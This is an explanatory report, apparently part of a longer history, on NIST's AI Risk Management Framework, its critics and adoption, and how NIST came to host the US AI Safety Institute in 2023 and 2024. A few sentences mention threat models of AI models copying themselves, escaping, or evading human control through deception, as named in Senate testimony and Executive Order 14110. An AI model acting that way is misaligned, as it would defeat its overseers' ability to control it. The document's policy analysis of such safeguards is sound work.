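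NIST did not put the scale in the framework. A month after the release, Barrett and colleagues concluded in a revision of their paper that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They had also recommended a separate profile for general-purpose AI, but thought it would need more research and might have to wait for a later publication.

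### What the open process bought and what it cost

The process won NIST a lot of goodwill. By the launch, the agency had heard from more than 240 organizations in industry, universities, civil society and government, according to MeriTalk. The Republican chair of the House science committee and its senior Democrat both praised the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023) called it "a global public good", although NIST had accepted only part of what the institute wanted. Such support helps an agency that relies on persuasion. But a voluntary document is easier to praise than a binding one, and the number of participants doesn't show how many agreed with the text.

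The process took half a year longer than the one for the Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST had waited almost seven months after the Act before starting it. The last comment period closed on September 29, 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A faster process would have widened that gap. The more serious problem was that NIST published version 1.0 without a profile for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, although commenters had already pointed to them.

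The most important omission is thresholds, meaning fixed points at which an organization must act. NIST declined to set any in either draft because acceptable risk depends on the use and the organization. This is a fair argument against a single limit for everyone, and carmakers, insurers and software companies would probably not have agreed on one. NIST also dropped the concept paper's "implementation tiers", which were meant to help organizations judge whether their resources and procedures were sufficient. Even the Berkeley researchers saw little value in the tiers.

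Commenters had asked for examples as well as rules. Barrett and colleagues suggested borrowing examples from the EU's draft AI Act. McClean offered one in which a company counts how many customers a day give up on its chatbot and ask for a person, and reviews the system if the number reaches 20. NIST could have included a few such examples without binding anyone. It is hard to blame the lack of thresholds on the consultation alone, since NIST had chosen a non-prescriptive framework before the first comment arrived and some comments favored a more prescriptive one.

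## What the AI Risk Management Framework says

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising, has two parts. In the first, NIST explains what it means by risk and by trustworthy AI. The second contains the Core, a list of 72 outcomes for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Organizations can adopt all, some or none of the outcomes.

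### Risk and the obstacles to measuring it

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It gives no formula, but the simplest is to multiply the two, which makes a 1% chance of losing $1 million as large a risk as a 10% chance of losing $100,000. NIST also counts harm that is hard to price, including harm to people outside the organization, to society and to the planet.

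NIST lists seven obstacles to measuring AI risks:

- *Third parties*: a developer and its customer may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method.
- *Emergent risks*: organizations have to notice new risks before they can measure them.
- *Metrics*: experts disagree about how to measure risk and trustworthiness, and people can game a metric or rely on one that is too simple.
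- *Timing*: a test early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one.
- *Real-world settings*: a system may behave differently outside the laboratory.
- *Inscrutability*: some systems are opaque or badly documented.
- *Human baseline*: judging a system that replaces a person requires a comparison with that person's work, which AI may do in a different way.

NIST adds that a risk isn't necessarily high or low just because nobody can measure it.

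### The seven characteristics

The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI come partly from international standards and partly from NIST's own earlier reports:

- *Valid and reliable*: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.
- *Safe*: under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.
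- *Secure and resilient*: it keeps out unauthorized users, and it withstands unexpected events or at least fails gracefully.
- *Accountable and transparent*: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- *Explainable and interpretable*: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means for their purposes.
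- *Privacy-enhanced*: it protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by using less personal data.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed*: it addresses discrimination and other harmful bias. NIST warns that removing bias isn't always enough, because a system with balanced predictions may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics. A door lock that opens at random is not trustworthy, even if it protects the owner's privacy. "Accountable and transparent" runs alongside all the others, since outsiders can't easily check whether a system is safe or fair without information about it.

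The characteristics can conflict. If a company has little data, techniques that protect privacy may make its system less accurate, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST says analysis can reveal such a tradeoff but can't determine how to resolve it. It says the choice depends on the context and the values at stake, and that organizations should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests that great accuracy can't make up for serious unfairness, though NIST sets no minimum for any of the seven characteristics.

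Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that in recent experiments, training a model to do better on one such property consistently made others worse. It concludes that no framework exists for managing these tradeoffs.

### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups 72 numbered outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, into 19 categories under four functions.

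- *Govern* covers the policies, people and culture behind everything else. The organization has a process for deciding how much risk management it needs (Govern 1.3), and its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks (Govern 2.3).
- *Map* covers what the system is for and whom it could affect. The organization determines its risk tolerances (Map 1.5), examines what errors could cost (Map 3.2) and estimates the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1).
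- *Measure* covers testing. The organization demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable (Measure 2.5), evaluates its fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) and records any risks that it can't or won't measure (Measure 1.1).
- *Manage* covers what to do about the results. The organization decides whether to proceed (Manage 1.1), chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk (Manage 1.3) and makes sure that somebody can switch the system off (Manage 2.4).

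NIST expects most organizations to begin with Govern and then Map, but they can perform the functions in any order and should return to them as the system changes.

### The Playbook and the profiles

The framework lists outcomes, such as "fairness and bias are evaluated", without specifying how a company should achieve them. NIST therefore wrote an online companion, the Playbook, which offers suggested actions, questions to document and further reading for each outcome. NIST says readers can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like, and it keeps the suggestions "specific but not too granular" so that they don't become prescriptive.

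A profile adapts the framework to a setting, such as hiring, or to a technology that many industries use. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. An organization can also write one profile of its current practices and another of its goals, then work to close the gaps between them, as it might with the Cybersecurity Framework.

Others have written more detailed versions of the framework. The Cyber Risk Institute's version for financial companies has 230 control objectives with examples of suitable evidence, according to *AI-GRACE* (2026). *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) contains guidance for the framework's subcategories and marks some steps as high priority.

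### A worked example

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees wants to install a face-matching door. Each employee taps a badge, and a camera compares their face with the photograph on file. A false positive lets in somebody with a stolen badge, and a false negative keeps an employee outside until a guard comes. Group A has 1,600 employees and group B has 400, and everyone enters once a day. The numbers in this example are invented.

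| Invented figures | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group A | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| False positive rate, group B | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False negative rate, group A | 1% | 3% |
| False negative rate, group B | 2% | 6% |
| Employees wrongly refused per day, group A | 16 | 48 |
| Employees wrongly refused per day, group B | 8 | 24 |

Under the *Govern* function, an executive takes responsibility for the door. The company checks the laws on biometric data and discrimination, and decides who may change the threshold.

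*Map.* The company writes down what the door is for and considers whether a guard could do the job without AI. It then estimates the risks from the supplier's error rates. It expects 20 attempts a year to use stolen badges, ten in each group, and assumes that an intrusion would cost $5 million and a wrongful refusal $5 in lost time. Over 250 working days, the expected costs are:

- lower threshold: $55,000 for intrusions + $30,000 for refusals = $85,000
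- higher threshold: $5,500 for intrusions + $90,000 for refusals = $95,500

The lower threshold looks better, but the higher one would be better by $101,000 to $140,000 if an intrusion cost $10 million. The totals also don't show that Group B makes up a fifth of the staff but receives a third of the refusals.

Under the *Measure* function, the company repeats the supplier's test at its own entrance, in its own lighting, and reports the results for each group separately. In this example, its error rates match the supplier's. The company also records that it can't measure how often thieves will try the door.

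In the *Manage* function, the company decides whether to go ahead. It might add a PIN code to make stolen badges less useful, accept the remaining risk, and give employees a way to complain about refusals.

Under Measure 2.6, the company should also show that the remaining risk doesn't exceed its risk tolerance. NIST doesn't specify how much error is tolerable, so three companies could all follow the framework and reach different decisions about the door. One might allow a false positive rate of up to 0.2% for any group and choose the lower threshold. A second might allow only 0.05% and need the higher one. A third might insist that no group's false positive rate be more than double another's, and reject the door at both settings because the difference is tenfold.

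### Who sets the tolerance

The AI Risk Management Framework deliberately "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organization's "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of its objectives. It says organizations should follow any limits that a regulator or their industry has already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves if there are none.

NIST's reason for this is that acceptable risk depends on the use and the organization. That reason is much weaker when the organization that sets the tolerance isn't the one that suffers the harm. In the example, managers decide how often the employees in group B have to wait outside. NIST wants companies to consult the people affected, but under Measure 1.3 they do so "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk has less reason to consult them.

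The Playbook is somewhat stricter. NIST's *Map* suggests setting a maximum risk above which the organization won't deploy a system, and considering a "no-go" if the risks are too difficult to map. It adds that such decisions should stay independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests, which is a lot to ask of managers whose company has already paid for the system.

NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved. It gives no examples, but frontier models are a plausible one.

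### Who decides when to stop

The AI Risk Management Framework seems to set a limit in one sentence, which says that organizations should stop when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, and wait until they can sufficiently manage the risks.

People can often observe severe harm that is already happening, but it is harder to say when a catastrophic risk is "present". NIST's own definition of risk includes probability, and a powerful technology nearly always has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. If any chance counted, hardly anyone could develop advanced AI, so NIST presumably meant a chance above some level, but it didn't specify that level. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance that its model helps somebody kill thousands of people at one in a thousand, and a rival with a similar model puts it at one in a million. Neither could tell from the sentence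 whether to stop. NIST also didn't explain what "sufficiently" managing the risk would mean, so a developer that did stop wouldn't know when it could start again.

The sentence is also easy to miss. It appears in the first part of the framework, in a passage about setting priorities, and none of the 72 outcomes in the Core mentions catastrophic risk. A company that used only the Core would find just the general question of whether to proceed.

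NIST doesn't say who decides whether the sentence applies, but the rest of the document suggests that the developer's leadership does. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risks, and an appendix assigns governance and oversight to management, senior leadership and the board. Advocacy groups and standards bodies can propose boundaries, but NIST doesn't give them a veto. An independent assessor is optional, because Measure 1.3 lets the company use its own experts instead, provided they weren't front-line developers of the system.

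*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) treats this arrangement as a merit because it keeps authority with the organization that uses the system rather than the model's supplier. That makes sense for the door, since the organization knows its own entrance and staff better than any supplier does, but less sense for a catastrophic risk, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the organization. A frontier developer also profits from releasing its model, and NIST notes that developers often don't know how others will use their systems. The people making the decision therefore have a reason to continue and may lack the information to see that they should stop. Employees or legislators can still cite the sentence when challenging them, which may be its main practical use.

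### How many organizations use it

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls the framework widely adopted and notes that Colorado recognized it as a basis for a legal defense in an AI law that the state replaced in 2026. Surveys give a more modest picture. In the AI Index's 2025 survey with the consulting firm McKinsey, 33% of organizations said the framework influenced their decisions on responsible AI, as Stanford HAI reported. That put it behind three others:

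- the EU's data protection law, the GDPR: 60%
- the EU AI Act: 43%
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI: 36%

A third is a respectable share for a voluntary American document in an international survey. But "influence" could mean anything from running a full program based on the framework to having read a summary of it. The 2025 survey was the first to include the framework, so it can't show whether use is growing.

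The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide and found that 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risks, while 62% had already trained employees in AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026).

It is also unclear how much these policies achieve. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organizations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The share reporting AI incidents stayed at 8%, and those that had incidents tended to have more of them. Companies were probably using more AI and may have become better at noticing problems, so these figures don't show that the policies failed. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced incidents, up from 17%, but these were self-assessments.

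### Paperwork and results

Critics often say the framework rewards documents more than results. Of its 72 outcomes, 38 mention documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map. Under Measure 2.10, for instance, the organization examines and documents the system's privacy risk. A company that found a serious privacy problem and wrote it down would have achieved that outcome. It should then respond under Manage, but it may respond by accepting the risk.

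Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find out where the process breaks down. (Broniatowski also wrote NIST's 2021 report on the psychology of explanation.) They had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a consumer lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the employee in charge of the AI system. In each role, it had to apply the framework to three difficult situations, such as apparent discrimination in lending. The lender used a conventional model to score applicants in half the runs and a language model to help staff assess loans in the other half. A language model then graded the 120 responses.

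Every response turned the framework into sensible tasks for the role, but only 57 improved the organization's ability to govern the system, for example by getting a warning to someone who could act on it. 22 included a believable way to reduce risk.

| Result | Responses |
|---|---|
| Improved governance: top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Improved governance: line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Improved governance: middle manager | 6 of 30 |
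| Improved governance: employee in charge of the system | 3 of 30 |
| Plausibly reduced risk: scoring model | 17 of 60 |
| Plausibly reduced risk: language model assistant | 5 of 60 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the differences between roles to authority, not to better reasoning by executives. The people closest to a system often see problems first but can't change how the company uses it. In the door example, a guard might notice that group B employees keep getting stuck outside but couldn't adjust the threshold. The scoring model was easier to govern because managers could monitor its scores and cutoffs. Much of the risk with the assistant came from how much staff relied on it.

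These results are only suggestive. No real employees took part, the study covered one industry, and Simons and Broniatowski describe their scoring as an unvalidated diagnostic tool. The scoring also produced part of the gap between the roles, since a response couldn't get full marks for governance without a strong link to somebody with authority. Still, the simulated employees had unusually clear information about who could decide what, so real organizations might do worse.

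Simons and Broniatowski argue that companies can easily hold meetings and produce dashboards and policies while avoiding costly steps such as restricting a system or delaying its release, which turns adoption into "compliance activity".

This criticism has reasonable replies. NIST never promised that the framework would be enough, and wrote that using it alone would not create the right incentives. Some outcomes also require results, such as demonstrating that a system is valid and reliable. Documents are also useful, because without a record of the door's error rates for each group, nobody could later challenge the decision to install it. Simons and Broniatowski accept part of this defense. They think a framework can be valuable before it measurably reduces any risk, for instance by showing an organization which problems it has no means of correcting.

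The defense would be stronger with evidence that organizations using the framework end up with more trustworthy systems. In version 1.0, NIST left measuring such improvements to future work, and it expected to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that, for each activity, the Playbook could state which decision the activity should improve, who has the authority to make that decision and what they could do to correct a problem. This change wouldn't have to wait for the review.

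## How NIST became the home for frontier AI work in 2023

In January 2023, NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework without a profile for general-purpose models. By November, President Biden had ordered NIST to produce guidance on those models, and his administration had announced that the agency would run a US AI Safety Institute. NIST was a less obvious choice at the time than it seems now, because senators from both parties had spent part of the year discussing a new agency with the power to license AI models, and the best-known plan for one gave NIST no role.

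### A website and a request for money

NIST's first step after the framework was a website, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, which opened on March 30, according to ANSI's *New NIST Artificial Intelligence Resource Center Compiles Federal Guidance on AI* (2023). The site offered the framework, the first complete version of the Playbook, a tracker of AI standards around the world and a collection of metrics. NIST also posted a draft glossary as a spreadsheet. These resources were useful to companies that had already decided to follow the framework, but they did not show how dangerous a particular chatbot was.

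On April 20, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023), which calls for more funding for NIST's work on measuring AI systems. The post argues that governments have to be able to measure these systems before they can regulate them well. It mentions calls for new federal agencies and for a pause in AI development, and presents the NIST funding as a simpler, "shovel ready" idea.

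In its 2023 memo *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, Anthropic asked Congress for $15 million and 22 positions more than NIST's AI programs had in fiscal year 2023. NIST had requested about $5 million and 11 positions. Anthropic estimated that its proposal would double the AI staff, which implies that NIST had about 22 positions for all its AI work.

Anthropic wanted NIST to spend part of the money on a voluntary testbed for large language models, modeled on the face recognition tests. Before releasing a model, developers would bring it to NIST to look for risks and compare it with the best models available. NIST would also check whether the evaluations companies and universities already used were scientifically valid.

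The comparison with face recognition is imperfect. Nobody has a list of right answers for everything a chatbot might do, and Anthropic itself warned that harmful behavior may appear only after release. A company also has less to gain from a test of how much its model would help somebody build a weapon than from a high face recognition ranking.

In an interview for VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted that it was "a little weird" for a company like his to propose this. He argued that without public money, industry alone would decide how to measure AI, because it was paying for the work. That is a fair point, though Anthropic was also recommending an examiner with no power to punish it. To its credit, the company described the proposal as a complement to regulation and did not claim that measurement would solve everything.

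Anthropic, too, considered an agency other than NIST. In June, it sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, which was studying how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic (2023) wrote that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI. It considered NTIA as a possible coordinating body that would set standards with NIST and other agencies.

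### The calls for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a much bolder idea at a Senate hearing on May 16. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would introduce if they were in charge, Altman said he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023). The agency could also revoke licenses. Altman wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts to audit the results.

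Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also supported a new federal agency. He compared it with the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies may sell them, and wanted it to be able to recall AI products. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, preferred the comparison with nuclear power, because building a reactor requires a license. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a new agency.

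The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. She told the senators that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. She worried that building an agency would delay action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted both approaches. She couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and she pointed out that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate by use.

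Altman narrowed his proposal in his answer to Hirono, saying that the models of 2023 didn't need a licensing agency and that he had in mind much more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence. A license may also be easier for a large company like OpenAI to get than for a small competitor. But his proposal had an advantage over Anthropic's, because the agency he described could keep a dangerous model off the market, whereas NIST could only publish a bad result, and only if the developer had let it run the test.

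The two proposals could have coexisted. Altman's agency would have needed tests to decide which models required a license and which were safe enough to get one, and NIST was a natural choice to develop them. The executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the House science committee in June that the country might need a new organization to license AI software. CSET added that licensing would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and harm.

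Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the licensing idea into an outline for a law. They announced it on September 8, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. The Office of Senator Blumenthal listed the main conditions for a license:

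- a risk management program
- tests before release
- rules for handling data
- reports of harmful incidents

The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would help protect it from industry capture. People harmed by an AI system could sue. The one-page outline doesn't mention NIST, and it leaves open how large the body would be, what it would cost and who would write its tests.

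Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Durbin had been more cautious at the May hearing about what to expect from the Senate, saying it had been created to "slow things down".

### NIST turns to generative AI

While the senators were discussing new agencies, NIST started to fill the largest gap in its framework. On June 22, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group on generative AI, with volunteers from companies, universities and government. The group would first gather material for a profile applying the framework to generative AI, then support NIST's testing work, including the agency's part in an event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In the longer term, NIST wanted the group to explore how generative AI could help with health, the environment and climate change.

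This was a modest effort for a technology changing so quickly, because volunteers can collect good advice but can't spend months testing a company's unreleased model. Still, by the summer NIST had a project, and people working on it, that an executive order could build on. In July, Raimondo joined President Biden at the White House to announce voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies.

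### What Executive Order 14110 asked of NIST

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers topics as varied as visas and hospitals, but most of NIST's tasks are in Section 4, on safety and security.

Several of them concern "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly what others call frontier models. The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

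- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically in powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. The definition is more concrete than anything in the AI RMF, where NIST had written about catastrophic risk without naming any dangerous capabilities.

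The table sets out the main tasks. The deadlines run from October 30, 2023, unless it says otherwise.

| Task | Section | Deadline | Earlier NIST work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 270 days | AI RMF; generative AI working group |
| Secure development practices for generative AI and dual-use models | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | 270 days | Secure Software Development Framework |
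| Start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, especially harmful capabilities | 4.1(a)(i)(C) | 270 days | Technology evaluations, such as face recognition, but none of dangerous capabilities |
| Red-teaming guidelines | 4.1(a)(ii) | 270 days | Draft classification of attacks; TrojAI |
| Testing environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 270 days | Dioptra, a platform for testing models |
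| Report on labeling, detecting and tracing synthetic content | 4.5(a) | 240 days | No guideline on the subject |
| Guidance on synthetic content | 4.5(b) | 180 days after the report | No guideline on the subject |
| Plan for global work on AI standards | 11(b)(i) | 270 days | 2019 standards plan; work in standards bodies |

The order formally assigns the tasks on synthetic content and global standards to the Secretary of Commerce, and mentions NIST's director only for the other tasks. But NIST counts these two tasks among the work the order gave it.

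NIST also received some smaller tasks. Within 180 days, it had to start working with industry on ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers could spot customers trying to obtain dangerous sequences (Section 4.4(b)(ii)). Within a year, it had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical technique that lets an organization publish facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person (Section 9(b)). It also had to produce tools to help agencies follow a White House policy on their use of AI, within 90 days of the policy's release (Section 10.1(d)(i)).

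NIST's earlier work prepared it well for only some of these tasks. For the generative AI companion, it had a framework to extend and a group already gathering material. For red-teaming, it had little more than names for the attacks a tester might try. Its record was weakest on dangerous capabilities. The order also demanded the least there, requiring NIST only to launch an initiative within 270 days, not to finish any benchmarks.

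The schedule was tight all the same. NIST had taken eighteen months to write the AI RMF alone. Now it had about half that time for several documents at once. (What it delivered belongs to the story of 2024.)

### How the order gave NIST's advice some force

NIST's guidelines remained voluntary, but the order tied them to other agencies' powers, much as President Obama's order had done for the Cybersecurity Framework.

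Red-teaming is the clearest example of NIST's influence. Section 4.2 of the executive order required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report the models' performance in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to replicate itself. NIST's guidance would therefore affect what companies told the government, but the order did not set a minimum score or allow anyone to block a release because of a bad result.

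The order used the AI RMF in a similar way. Section 4.3 directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Agencies with authority over that infrastructure then had to take steps to mandate the guidelines, or suitable parts of them. Section 10.1 directed the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and to draw some of them from the framework.

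All of these arrangements would last only as long as the order itself.

### What went to other agencies

The order spread the work on advanced AI across the government and gave NIST none of the parts that involved compulsion or the most sensitive weapons knowledge.

The Secretary of Commerce was responsible for compute reporting and had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Until the department set other limits, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

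Nuclear, chemical and biological tests went largely to the Department of Energy. Section 4.1(b) gave the department 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model's output could create threats in these fields or to critical infrastructure, and to build them as far as its budget allowed. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already had people who could judge whether a model's answer about a warhead was dangerous, while NIST had no comparable staff.

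The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people could misuse AI to develop weapons and to recommend ways of overseeing the models. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies to study AI and biological risks.

NTIA had to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days on the risks and benefits of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

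The White House order divided frontier AI work among agencies rather than giving it all to NIST. NIST would write the general methods, the Energy Department would build the most sensitive tests, and the Commerce Department would collect the companies' reports. The order doesn't mention an AI safety institute.

### The announcement in Britain

Two days later, on November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris said in a London speech that she and Biden had established the US AI Safety Institute, which would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Harris and Raimondo were in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. According to MeriTalk, Harris announced six other initiatives the same day, including a draft policy on the government's use of AI.

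The department's press release was a little more careful about the tense. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), it said that it "will establish" the institute through NIST, to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It listed these functions:

- help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models
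- develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content
- provide testing environments in which researchers can evaluate new risks and address known ones
- work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's

The institute would also support the department's tasks under the order. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) described it as part of the agencies' new duties under the order.

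The listed functions fit the institute's stated purpose rather badly. Leading the evaluation of the most advanced models sounds like a job for a laboratory that examines them itself, but three of the four functions concern standards, facilities for other researchers and cooperation abroad, and the fourth concerns labeling content. The announcement didn't include a budget, a staff size, the name of a director or an explanation of how the institute would get access to models before their release.

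### Why the choice fell on NIST

In the official explanation, Raimondo said that the department would "build on NIST’s long history of developing standards". That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the administration chose a standards agency when the most prominent proposals that year had been about licenses. The public record contains no account of the internal discussion, so the reasons must be inferred from what the order did and what the alternatives would have required.

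The best-supported reason is the legal limit on executive orders. A president can tell existing agencies to use the powers they already have, and a department can set up a new office with money it already controls. But only Congress could have created an agency with the power to refuse a license, or given it a budget. Blumenthal and Hawley had an outline and no law. The order is full of signs of this limit:

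- Section 13(b) makes all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations".
- Section 3(a) leaves independent regulators out of its definition of an agency, and elsewhere the order merely encourages them to act.
- The new White House AI Council in Section 12 has the job of coordinating agencies, not regulating companies.

This alone would have ruled out Altman's agency in October 2023. But it doesn't explain why NIST got the institute, because the order also gave work to the Energy Department, Homeland Security and NTIA, which were existing agencies too.

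NIST's legal mandate helps explain why the White House chose it. Several of the order's tasks seem to continue the agency's duties under the 2020 Act and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which had added testbeds. Congress had already given NIST the job of writing AI guidance, and that might have been reason enough to assign it the order's guidance work. But the mandate may have been less necessary than it seems, since President Trump had ordered an AI standards plan from NIST in 2019, before Congress had given the agency any AI duties. The mandate also didn't determine who should examine frontier models, since no company had to show its models to NIST.

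The finished framework clearly mattered. The order mentions the AI RMF in at least six places and calls for a "companion" to it, which it would make little sense for anyone but NIST to write. The framework does much less to explain why NIST also got the institute. It contains no tests, and its 72 outcomes would be little help to a team trying to find out whether a model could design a virus, so it probably did more for NIST's reputation than for its ability to test anything. Britain put its own AI Safety Institute in a government ministry that had no framework like NIST's.

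NIST was the obvious agency to prepare the global standards plan because it has a legal duty to coordinate federal standards work and has staff on the international committees. Federal Register text also describes the aim of the guidelines in Section 4.1 as promoting "consensus industry standards", which is close to how NIST has always worked. But standards committees need years to agree on a document, and the administration wanted an agency to evaluate models that might be out of date in one. NIST's standing in those committees would not have been a reason to choose it for that work.

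Trust in NIST is harder to assess. Praise for its framework had shown that it had supporters in both parties, and Anthropic noted bipartisan support for American leadership in critical technologies at a budget hearing in April. But supporting that broad goal is not the same as promising to back an AI safety institute. Anthropic's memo is better evidence, because in it a frontier developer asked for NIST to test language models before their release, six months before the order. The memo's list of projects overlaps with the order's tasks on evaluation and testing environments. Somebody in the White House may have read the memo, or both documents may just have drawn on the same ideas.

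Support from industry and both parties cannot have been enough by itself, because a proposed licensing agency had that kind of support too. The head of OpenAI asked for one under oath, and Republicans and Democrats agreed with him, but it didn't exist by the time Biden signed the order. But trust could make a voluntary arrangement workable, since the institute would need companies' permission to see their models.

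The summit probably explains the timing of the announcement. Britain had its own institute, and an American one gave the two governments something to coordinate. But Harris could just as easily have announced an institute in the Energy Department, so the summit doesn't explain the choice of NIST.

None of these reasons alone would have given NIST the whole role. Most plausibly, an executive order could assign the work only to existing agencies, and NIST's mandate and framework then made it the natural choice to write the guidance. Once NIST had those tasks, putting the institute there was simpler than splitting the work again. Evaluating frontier models was the part of the role that NIST's record supported least. The Energy Department had a reasonable claim to that job, at least where weapons were concerned, and might have won it if the administration had thought of the institute mainly as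 a testing laboratory.

The administration seems to have had a broader plan. In prepared remarks for the institute's first workshop on November 17 (NIST, 2023), an official described the approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures" with "sophisticated standards and evaluation capabilities". The companies had already made their voluntary commitments and NIST would supply the standards and evaluations, so the plan did not require an agency with regulatory power.

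## What the AI Safety Institute did in 2024 and how much it inherited

The US AI Safety Institute began 2024 without a director or any agreement giving it access to unreleased models. By the end of the year, it had a leadership team, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and published test results for one model from each company. It took some of its people and its way of gathering outside advice from NIST's earlier AI program, but testing frontier models was almost entirely new to the agency.

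### Old and new leaders

NIST posted the institute's first two appointments on February 7, 2024. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had worked on financial regulation and technology policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* calls her a driving force behind the domestic parts of Executive Order 14110. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the AI RMF, became chief technology officer, in charge of the main technical programs.

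Five more leaders followed on April 16, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, was the most important for model testing. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that could threaten national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. At OpenAI, Christiano had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had also started one of the first projects in which outsiders tested frontier models for their developers, experience that no one could have gained in NIST's own AI program.

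Two of the other newcomers had links to the older work. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had helped with the AI RMF. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had managed programs at IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind TrojAI.

### The dispute over Christiano

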